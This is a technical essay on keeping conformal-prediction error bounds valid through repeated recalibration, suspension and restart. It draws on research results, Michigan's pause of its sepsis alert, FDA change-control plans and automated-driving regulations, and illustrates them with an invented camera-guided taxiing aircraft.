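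With several vehicles, one vehicle's bound can also affect another's errors. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) tested this on teams of ground robots and drones. Over ten updates of 300 missions each, their method kept coverage above its 90% target by allowing for changes in every group's margin. When each robot allowed only for changes in its own margin, coverage among the drones in one task fell below the target after the fifth update.

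Strong feedback can make a useful guarantee impossible. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors that influence their own data, such as a bank's lending rule that affects who later defaults. Let L be the largest change in the data distribution, measured by total variation, per unit change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage in every such environment without sometimes giving a prediction set that includes every possible outcome. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with no feedback (L = 0), that is about four times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. At the invented airport, a fourfold increase would mean collecting data on 40 wet days instead of ten.

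### Avoiding the feedback

Some methods limit how much the controller can change. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a policy known to be safe to decide how far a new policy can depart from it. It reweights the old data by how much more likely the new policy is to take each action. Unlike the density ratios of camera images, these weights can be exact, because the designers know both policies. The method suits systems that choose their actions at random, such as language models. It would not work directly for an aircraft controller that always gives the same steering command in the same situation, because a new command would have had zero probability under the old controller.

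Another approach is to make the error bound valid wherever the controller takes the vehicle. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) gives a safety guarantee for robot navigation that holds when engineers change the planner's settings, but *Who Moved My Distribution?* notes that it covers only static surroundings. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* instead adds an allowance to the bound for each region, based on the region's size and how quickly errors can change within it. Smaller regions need smaller allowances, but each has less calibration data.

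The aircraft operator can avoid the feedback more simply by choosing the controller and speed before collecting the calibration data, so that the data and the proof apply to the same controller at the same speed. For example, the aircraft could make 59 supervised wet runs at 4 m/s, steering by camera with the controller it will use in service. If every error stays below 1.3 m, the operator has 95% confidence that at least 95% of such runs are safe, provided the proof's other assumptions hold. To return to 10 m/s in the rain, the operator would need new runs at that speed and a bound of at most 1.0 m.

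## What does a guarantee mean after many recalibrations?

An airport with changeable weather might recalibrate its camera system ten times a year. Each recalibration produces a bound with its own guarantee, but a regulator will also want to know what is guaranteed for the whole year. Ten separate 95% guarantees don't establish this, because some calibration sets may be unrepresentative by chance, every change can cause misses before the alarm, and the operator decides which periods to count.

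Li contrasts two people who need different things from the same forecasts. A dispatcher bidding on the next delivery of electricity needs the next interval to have 90% coverage. An auditor reviewing a finished quarter needs 90% of that quarter's outcomes to have fallen inside their intervals. Intervals that are too wide for half the quarter and too narrow for the other half can satisfy the auditor without ever giving the dispatcher 90% coverage.

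### The right share of misses in the long run

Adaptive conformal inference is a method for the auditor. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working miscoverage level α_t after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size, 0.005 in the paper's experiments. With a 5% target, each miss lowers α_t by 0.00475 and each success raises it by 0.00025, so the changes cancel out when 1 in 20 runs is a miss.

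Over the first T runs, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

whatever the data do. The proof needs no assumption about the data because it follows from the update rule alone. If α_t drops below zero, the prediction set contains every possible value, so the next run cannot miss and α_t has to rise. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next run must miss and α_t has to fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The distance α_t has moved since the start is γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so this difference has a fixed limit too.

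For the invented aircraft, with α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the limit is 191/T. Reducing it to 1 percentage point takes 19,100 labelled runs, or almost nine years at six a day. A larger step would be faster but would make the bound less stable. The proof also relies on infinite bounds. Eleven misses in a row would push α_t below zero and make the bound infinite for about nine runs. The aircraft cannot taxi safely on an infinite bound, so these runs amount to a suspension, but the formula counts them all as successes.

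Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility with a 90% coverage target. They examined 12 stocks and showed four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, average coverage over 500 trading days always stayed within the range around 90% that independent random misses would produce.

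A method can meet a long-run coverage target with uninformative prediction sets. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, by Liang, Ren and Chen, describes one whose sets are always either empty or contain every possible value, yet whose average coverage is exactly on target. The aircraft operator could do the same by declaring an infinite bound for 19 of every 20 runs and a bound of zero for the other. The miss rate would be 5%, and none of the bounds would contain any information about the camera.

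Adaptive conformal inference does use the data, but Li found that it has a milder form of the same weakness. In a simulation with one abrupt change, the gap between the method's miss rate since the change and its target shrank in proportion to 1/m after m forecasts. But after 5,000 forecasts, the next interval's coverage still differed from 90% by an average of 7.8 percentage points, because the fixed step kept moving the threshold.

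Li also tested a version that restarts on the announced date of a change. In simulation, the restart cut the average gap between the miss rate and its target from 3.2 percentage points to 0.8 over the first 50 forecasts after the change. Emptying the calibration set, which Li recommends for the dispatcher, left a gap of 4.9 points. Real changes are often too small for the restart to matter. Of nine announced changes in power markets and at a central bank, only Australia's move to five-minute settlement was large enough for a gain to be detectable. Even there, when Li checked each method's 50th interval after the change against later forecast errors, that interval's coverage was at least 45 points away from 90%.

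### Small total deviation from the target

A stricter measure, called regret, is the expected sum of the gaps at every run, so good and bad periods cannot cancel. Each gap is the absolute difference between the target and the probability that the run's bound will hold, given all the data used to compute it. For the operator who alternates between infinite and zero bounds, the gap is 5 percentage points on 19 runs and 95 points on the twentieth. The average is 9.5 points, or 0.095, so the regret reaches 950 after 10,000 runs.

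Liang and colleagues designed an algorithm, DriftOCP, to keep regret low when conditions change at unknown times. It assumes independent cases and a scoring rule based on separate data, and works as follows:

1. Divide time into rounds of 3, 9, 27 cases and so on, and keep the bound fixed during each round.
2. After every case, look back over each stretch that starts in the current round and ends with that case. For a stretch of m cases, calculate |number covered − (1 − α)m| / √m.
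3. If the result exceeds a threshold σ for any stretch, declare a change. Start again with a round of three cases, using the old bound for them.
4. If a round ends without an alarm, compute a new bound from that round's scores and begin the next, longer round.

Dividing by √m makes short and long stretches comparable, because fluctuations in the number of covered cases normally grow in proportion to √m. Checking every starting point keeps an earlier period with too few misses from masking a later one with too many.

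For N abrupt changes in T steps, the regret is at most of order

√((N + 1)T)

apart from logarithmic factors. A rough calculation explains the formula. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, cite a bound for ordinary split conformal prediction in constant conditions, where the expected gap after t cases is at most about 1/(2√t). Added up over a stretch of L cases, this comes to about √L. If N changes divide T cases into N + 1 equal stretches, each contributes √(T/(N + 1)), and together they contribute √((N + 1)T). Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can achieve a lower order in the worst case.

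Ignoring constants and logarithms, three changes in 10,000 runs give a regret of 200, or an average gap of 2 points. With 99 changes in the same number of runs, the average gap is 10 points. An operator who expects a change every 100 runs therefore cannot get precise coverage from any algorithm.

A regret of 200 also means at most 700 expected misses in 10,000 runs, compared with 500 at exactly 95% coverage. But at 500 runs a day, the extra 200 could all come from a single day with 55% coverage.

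### Operating through the change

DriftOCP never suspends operation, so it relies on poor bounds while it learns. After an alarm, the first three runs use the bound that has just failed. The next nine use a bound from only three scores. The largest of the three comes closest to the 95% target, but it covers only 75% of new runs on average. The following 27 runs use the largest of nine scores, which covers 90% on average. The operator should expect about five misses in these 36 runs, compared with fewer than two at 95% coverage. This may be acceptable for forecasts of electricity demand. For the aircraft, these runs should take place in fallback mode or under supervision.

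The alarm can take far too long. For their theorem, Liang and colleagues set the alarm threshold σ to 24√log(4τ), where τ is the case at which the current round began. With a 95% target, a stretch of m consecutive misses gives a value of 0.95√m. The seventh round has only 2,187 cases, too few to reach the threshold even if they all miss. The eighth begins at case 3,280, and an alarm would take 6,052 consecutive misses, so no alarm is possible before case 9,331, even if every bound misses from the start. At six labelled runs a day, that is more than four years. With a 90% target, the earliest possible alarm is at case 17,364.

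Until then, the algorithm can adapt only at the end of a round. If rain cut coverage to 70% shortly after run 3,280, the dry bound would stay in use until run 9,840. The theorem describes how regret grows over very long periods, so an operator should not treat it as a guarantee for the first few years.

Liang and colleagues' experiments used a threshold of 4, which the theorem does not cover. With their 90% target, even an unbroken run of misses takes 20 cases to trigger an alarm. If coverage falls to 50%, the alarm typically comes within about 100 cases, and if it falls to 80%, within about 1,600.

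DriftOCP and adaptive conformal inference were compared on four simulated streams of 10,000 cases. In one stream the noise increased suddenly at steps 4,000 and 7,000, two streams changed gradually, and one stayed constant. With large steps, adaptive conformal inference recovered quickly from sudden changes but fluctuated in constant conditions. With small steps it was stable but slow to recover, and the best step size differed between streams. On each stream, DriftOCP's regret was close to that of adaptive conformal inference with the best step size, which an operator could not have known in advance.

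### What a strict long-run average costs

A limit on the long-run miss rate is still attractive because it can hold for any data. Gui and colleagues calculate the downside of such a limit when conditions are constant. They require the number of misses after T cases to stay within κT^(1−β) of its target, αT, for every T, so a larger β means a stricter limit.

Even a perfect bound cannot reliably meet a very strict limit on the number of misses, because misses are random. With exactly 95% coverage and 10,000 independent runs, the expected number of misses is 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. For κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the limit lets the count differ from 500 by up to 315, and random variation alone would almost never produce a larger difference. For β = 0.7, the limit allows a difference of only eight, so the method often has to change a perfect bound to keep the count within the limit.

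Gui and colleagues judge a method by the number of cases in which its prediction set covers the outcome and a perfectly calibrated one misses it, or the reverse. They prove that the smallest achievable number grows like √T for β up to 1/2, the same as without any limit, and like T^β for larger β.

Their method achieves these rates by departing from ordinary split conformal prediction only when the next outcome could break the limit. If a miss would make the number of misses too high, it gives a set containing every possible value. If a success would leave the number too low, it gives an empty set, which forces a miss. Adaptive conformal inference with steps chosen to meet the same kind of limit does worse, and its penalty grows like T^((1+β)/2). For β = 1/2 and 10,000 cases, that is 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constants. Simulations of 250,000 steps agreed with the predicted rates.

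Nobody should make an aircraft's bound fail on purpose because it has missed too rarely, so a safety regulator can limit only excess misses. Gui and colleagues also analyse separate limits for too many and too few misses, and find that the looser limit determines the rate. A strict cap on excess misses alone therefore leaves the rate at √T. To stay within the cap, the aircraft would sometimes need an infinite bound, which in practice means stopping camera-guided taxiing until enough runs have passed.

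### Confidence in every calibration

The operator can also aim for 95% confidence that every bound issued has at least 95% coverage in the conditions it was made for. The earlier minimum of 59 runs gives this confidence for a single calibration, but across ten independent calibrations, the chance that at least one bound has less than 95% coverage is about 39%.

To keep the total at δ = 5%, the operator can divide it into an error budget. The k-th calibration gets the share

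6δ / (π²k²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to δ even if the recalibrations never stop. By the union bound, the probability that any of the bounds falls short is then at most 5%. The largest of n scores meets the k-th share if 0.95ⁿ is no greater than that share. At six labelled runs a day, the required numbers are:

| Calibration | Permitted error | Runs needed | Wet days |
|---|---|---|---|
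| 1st | 3.04% | 69 | 12 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 96 | 16 |
| 5th | 0.12% | 131 | 22 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 158 | 27 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 248 | 42 |

Each doubling of k adds only about 27 runs, because the chance of an unlucky set falls exponentially with its size. The first ten calibrations need 1,274 runs in total, compared with 590 without a budget. An operator who knows in advance that there will be exactly ten can split the budget equally. Each calibration then gets 0.5% and needs 104 runs, for a total of 1,040.

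The budget protects only against unlucky calibration sets. It does not cover the runs between a change and its alarm, or a controller that alters the data by reacting to the new bound. The budget also tends to make later bounds larger, since the largest of 158 scores usually exceeds the largest of 69. If that pushes the bound above 1.0 m, the operator can collect more runs and exclude the worst few, as before.

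### False alarms over many retrainings

Restarting the monitor after each recalibration creates a new chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of 100 each time, ten monitors could have up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with up to 1% for a single monitor. The same budget can keep the total at 1%, with a threshold of about 165 for the first monitor and about 16,450 for the tenth. With the betting function 1.5 − p, the shortest possible delay is then 13 runs for the first monitor and 24 for the tenth.

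Vovk and colleagues propose two schedules for deciding when to retrain a model. Both divide the training data into three parts and build three monitors. Each monitor uses a model trained on two of the parts to test the third part and then the new data. The operator retrains when at least two of the three monitors signal a change. Both schedules initially use a threshold of 100 on each monitor's capital, but they detect later changes differently.

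The variable schedule uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which can be described as a betting game. Before every observation, a new gambler joins with a capital of 1 and then bets the same way as the others. The procedure adds up the gamblers' capital and raises an alarm when the total reaches C. If the distribution hasn't changed, the expected total grows by 1 per observation, so the average time to a false alarm is at least C observations. If the operator applies the procedure repeatedly, false alarms make up at most 1/C of observations in the long run.

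This controls how often false alarms occur, but not when. With C set to a million, the average time to a false alarm in simulations was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the alarms came within the first 320,000. Such early alarms could be a problem if retraining takes months to organise.

The operator retrains on a fixed schedule, and earlier only if there is strong evidence of a change. For a planned life of a million observations, Vovk and colleagues chose a CUSUM threshold of 400,000. In simulations, each monitor had less than a 1% chance of reaching it when nothing had changed, so three monitors produce at most 0.03 false alarms on average. An unnecessary retraining requires two false alarms, so its probability is at most half that, or 1.5%. The early threshold of 100 adds another 1.5% to this bound, for a total of 3%.

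The 3% chance of an unnecessary retraining applies to one planned life. Over ten planned lives, the chance of at least one could be as high as 30%, so a long-lived system needs a budget for unnecessary retrainings as well.

### Testing on the same data again

Labelled runs are scarce, so an operator may want to test each new version of the camera's network on the same recorded runs. This is dangerous even if the engineers never train on those runs, because each test result reveals something about the data.

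In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who exploits the reuse of test data. The original model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer tested 50 modifications on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each had passed. After a pass, the developer continued in the same direction. Each test had a 10% error level, with no correction for repeated testing.

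The procedure approved at least one inferior model in 75% of simulations. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had improved by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. Corrected procedures kept the probability of any bad approval to 10%.

The correction has to cover every test the developer might have run. Each test has two possible results, and each result can lead to a different next test, so a sequence of 15 tests is one path through a tree of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 5% error probability equally among them gives each about 0.00015%. For the aircraft, a single set of 262 runs would be enough to test 15 successive networks against a fixed bound, if a network passes only when none of its errors exceeds the bound. Using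 a fresh set for each network would take 112 runs per set, or 1,680 in total.

Reuse can therefore save a lot of data, but only if the engineers learn nothing except whether each network passed. The test is also strict, since a network whose errors stay within the bound in 99% of runs has only a 7% chance of passing on 262 runs. Once the weather changes, the recorded runs no longer represent the new conditions, even if the operator has kept them secret.

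Feng and colleagues make the correction less strict by passing each approved model's error share on to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between successive models. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, where most modifications were improvements, equal division led to two approvals on average, and their best method led to 5.5.

### Small losses that add up

A series of reasonable approvals can make a system much worse, even if each change is tested on new data. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last, the tenth can be much worse than the first.

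In one simulation, a developer repeatedly updated a diagnostic model judged on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was approved only if it was better on one measure and at most 5 points worse on the other. The developer alternated between the two measures, each time losing 2.5 points on one and gaining 1.25 on the other. When the policy compared each new version only with the last approved one, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Policies that compared each new version with all earlier approved versions and limited the total error kept both measures near 0.78.

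An aircraft operator could make the same mistake by accepting any new bound that is at most 5 cm larger than the last. After ten recalibrations, the bound could have grown by half a metre. The operator can prevent this by comparing every new bound with the 1.0 m that the controller tolerates.

Comparing only with the original model is not always better. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved, then alternately got worse and better. The policy that compared them with the original model approved about 43 models on average and ended with a sensitivity of 0.749. The policy that compared them with the last approved model approved about four and ended with a sensitivity of 0.801.

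The policies with error control count bad approvals within a moving window of 15 time steps, so old approvals eventually stop using up the budget. Feng and colleagues (2019) warn that without a window, the budget leaves too little power to approve good updates. They suggest a compromise in which experts review the whole system every couple of years and an automatic policy handles updates in between.

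Even these policies can fail when conditions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that they control errors only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution over the whole period. In a 2019 simulation in which the ranking of the models kept changing, a policy with error control had an average sensitivity of 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating.

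### Trying until a check passes

Repeated attempts also undermine the ordinary average guarantee. Suppose the operator needs a bound of at most 1.0 m, but only 85% of wet runs stay within it. A calibration set of 19 runs then has a 4.6% chance of giving a bound that small. If the operator discards every set with a larger bound and tries again, they have about a 60% chance of getting an acceptable bound within 20 attempts. Every acceptable bound covers at most 85% of wet runs. The promised 95% is an average over all calibration sets, including the ones the operator threw away.

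The error budget accounts for this if k counts every attempt, whether or not the operator used the result. An operator who fails nine times and then passes needs 158 runs for the tenth attempt, not 69. An outsider can check the count only if the operator records each attempt before seeing its scores.

### What an honest record would contain

The choice of which days to count can change a system's apparent safety as much as the choice of method. Suppose that conditions at the invented airport change ten times in a year. Each time, four days pass before the alarm (24 labelled runs at six a day), and the suspension lasts another ten. The guarantee is then in force on 265 days, but on 40 of them it is already out of date. If the miss rate is 30% on those 40 days and 4% on the other 225, the same year can produce three different figures:

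| Days counted | Number of days | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee in force and conditions unchanged | 225 | 4.0% |
| Guarantee in force | 265 | 7.9% |
| All days, with suspended days counted as successes | 365 | 5.8% |

The second figure belongs at the top of the record because it describes the risk the operator took. An operator could justify the first figure by arguing that the guarantee never applied after a change, but nobody knew about the change at the time, and the aircraft was relying on the bound. The third figure improves with every extra day of suspension, as it does for a method that gives infinite bounds.

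Li recommends that a report on a finished period give both its miss rate and the coverage of the threshold in force at its end. The operator cannot observe that coverage directly but can state a lower limit and the confidence behind it. A full record for the aircraft would include:

- every calibration attempt, including failures, with its date, weather, speed, number of runs and rule for choosing them;
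- each bound, its minimum coverage, and how much of the error budget it used;
- the number of misses among all labelled runs while a guarantee was in force, with the runs between each estimated change and its alarm shown separately;
- every alarm, what caused it if anyone found out, and how long the suspension lasted;
- every test on reused data, and what the engineers learned from it;
- the share of time suspended, and the weather on those days.

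In the example, the system was suspended for 100 of 365 days, or 27% of the year. Without that figure, a reader could not tell this system from one that had the same miss rate but was suspended on every wet day. The second system's record would contain no evidence about how well the camera works in rain.

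## How do operators and regulators suspend and restore systems in practice?

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed its patient population. Researchers have documented why the alerts stopped, but not how the hospital decided to bring them back. US guidance on medical software describes in detail how a manufacturer should test an updated model, but gives hospitals no rule for switching a model off.

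### Why Michigan switched off its sepsis alert

The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and that a score of 6 or more set off an alert. A hospital committee had chosen this threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

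Nurses reported too many alerts, but no statistical monitor detected the change. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift. One of them chaired the committee that decided to pause the alerts.

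Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that a threshold of 6 would produce in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case:

| Week starting (days after first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
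| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

At the earlier alert rate, the 6,634 patients in the week starting on day 21 would have set off about 620 alerts a day instead of 1,363.

These figures confirm the nurses' reports, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Pausing the alerts could still have been reasonable, because staff can respond to only so many. Many hospitals had also designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit patients with COVID-19.

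### How long the pause lasted

None of these three publications gives a restart date or restart criteria. In December 2021, Healthcare Purchasing News carried a university article, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, in which the committee's head, Karandeep Singh, says "we use an alerting threshold of 6". This suggests, but does not prove, that the alerts were back by then. They had certainly returned before November 2024, when Michigan moved its alerts from the original model to a new version.

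The hospital seems to have kept calculating scores during the pause, since Kamran and colleagues had scores for all adult hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020. The publications do not describe a substitute alert, so staff presumably relied on their own judgement and the usual tests.

A shortage of labelled cases was probably not the main obstacle to recalibration. If the hospital set the alert threshold at the lowest score among 59 independent sepsis patients, it would have 95% confidence of catching at least 95% of later cases, provided conditions stayed the same. Each patient's score would have to come from before the sepsis began. Kamran and colleagues identified 3,766 stays with sepsis over those 27 months, or about 140 a month, so collecting 59 cases would take less than two weeks.

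It is harder to establish whether conditions had settled. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert levelled off at 23% in the last two weeks of the study. But the mix of correct and false alerts can change while the alert rate stays constant, so a steady rate would not have been enough to justify a restart.

A threshold that catches 95% of cases could also have been useless, because a model that separates patients poorly needs a threshold so low that it flags nearly everyone. Kamran and colleagues found that the original model was poor even though most of their data came from before the pandemic. When they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the model's AUC was 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the threshold of 6, it caught 38% of cases, and only 8% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after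 doctors had begun to test or treat for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47 and the model caught 20% of cases. A return to the old conditions would therefore not have made the alert reliable.

### What replaced the model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Michigan's data begin on 11 November 2024, right after the hospital introduced the new version. That was four and a half years after the pause, so the new version replaced the original model too late to be a stopgap.

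The new version was more accurate at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A threshold calibrated in Atlanta would therefore miss more cases in Michigan, even though both sites had adjusted the model to local data.

Michigan's 60% also leaves out the 30.1% of its sepsis cases that met the criteria before scores began to count. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues (2026) ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available. If the alert follows the same rule, it catches only about 42% of all Michigan's cases before they meet the criteria. Of the patients the alert flagged, 13% developed sepsis.

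After the switch, the hospitals kept the original model running silently, which allowed them to compare the two versions on the same patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. An active alert can influence its own evaluation, because it may prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that later define a sepsis case. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

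### Choosing a remedy by its cause

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a committee to oversee AI systems and make it easy for staff to report problems. If a disease becomes more or less common, they recommend recalibrating the model and, if necessary, retraining it. After an unexpected event such as a pandemic, whether to deactivate the model temporarily or retrain it depends on what went wrong. Before using a model in a new setting, a hospital can run it silently and check its predictions.

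Some failures can be fixed by correcting the model's inputs, such as by wiping the taxiing aircraft's lens, without a new calibration set. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when a change in the hospital's record-keeping software altered how the same measurements were stored. Engineers fixed the problem by changing how the model received its data.

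This advice helps a hospital decide what to investigate, but it includes no numerical criteria for switching a model back on.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

A manufacturer that changes an approved medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety must normally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits this plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The agency explains what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and its summary of the August 2025 version lists the same three parts:

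- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes planned, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will carry them out. The manufacturer also has to state whether all devices will change in the same way or each site will get its own version.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

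An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is not binding. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure.

The 2024 text addresses several problems that also arise in statistical recalibration. Test data should be separate from training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer should explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the tests reflect current patients. It should also compare each updated device with both the original and the last modified version. Comparing with the original helps prevent the bio-creep described earlier.

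The manufacturer also has to choose its performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the update. It may test again if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is sensible if, for example, someone mislabelled the test data. But a manufacturer that looks for reasons to retest only after failures will eventually pass a bad update by luck. The FDA does not mention a statistical correction for this when it describes the exception.

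### Whether a plan can cover recalibration

The 2024 guidance allows plans to include performance improvements from retraining on new data, and it gives data drift as an example of a trigger. Its main text does not mention recalibration by name, but a new alert threshold or error bound could probably qualify if the manufacturer describes it in advance and can test it. A significant change outside the plan would probably need a new application, which could prolong a suspension.

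The type of change also matters. The FDA's example of retraining assumes patients from the intended population and the same type and range of input. This could cover a gradual change in patients' ages. It is a much poorer fit for a new disease that changes what a fever indicates, because the manufacturer would have had to plan for the disease before anyone knew about it.

The FDA is also willing to consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go. Such limits would be important for adaptive conformal inference, whose bound can become infinite.

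The main text leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, subject to the FDA's review, and sets no minimum coverage, confidence level or sample size. This makes sense for devices as different as ventilators and skin cancer software. The text also does not require a test of whether conditions have settled. Manufacturers should monitor devices after an update, but a model could pass every test on data from a period that has already ended.

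### A plan for the taxiing aircraft

The FDA does not regulate aircraft, but the invented taxiing operator could use the same format and take the numbers from the statistical methods. A plan for rain might specify:

- **The change:** replace the 0.8 m dry-weather bound with 1.3 m and reduce the taxiing speed to 4 m/s. The plan applies only up to a stated rain gauge reading and never to snow.
- **The data:** supervised runs made after the alarm, with the controller and speed intended for service. If the pilot has to brake, the run counts as a miss.
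- **The test:** 69 runs without an error above 1.3 m, which uses the first share of the error budget.
- **After a failure:** record the attempt and stay in fallback mode. A second attempt needs 96 new runs.
- **After a success:** restart the monitor with an empty record, and suspend the guarantee again if it raises an alarm.

A regulator could check such a plan before the first rain. The operator would then know what to collect as soon as the alarm sounds, and could not choose an easier test after seeing the results. The plan would still depend on later rain resembling the rain during the test.

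### Stopping and restarting automated vehicles

Rules for automated driving focus more on the fallback. SAE International's J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. One reason to enter this state is that the vehicle has left its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions the system was designed for.

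UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, sets separate conditions for stopping and resuming. When the system reaches the limits of its approved conditions, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it slows the vehicle to a standstill and switches off. Under the original regulation, the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle. The driver must also be available, the system must pass a self-check, and the road and weather must be suitable.

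The restart requirement prevents rapid switching back and forth. But the reactivation conditions concern the present state of the driver, vehicle and road. They do not include a sample of recent perception errors or a stated coverage, so a slightly misaligned camera could pass the self-check.
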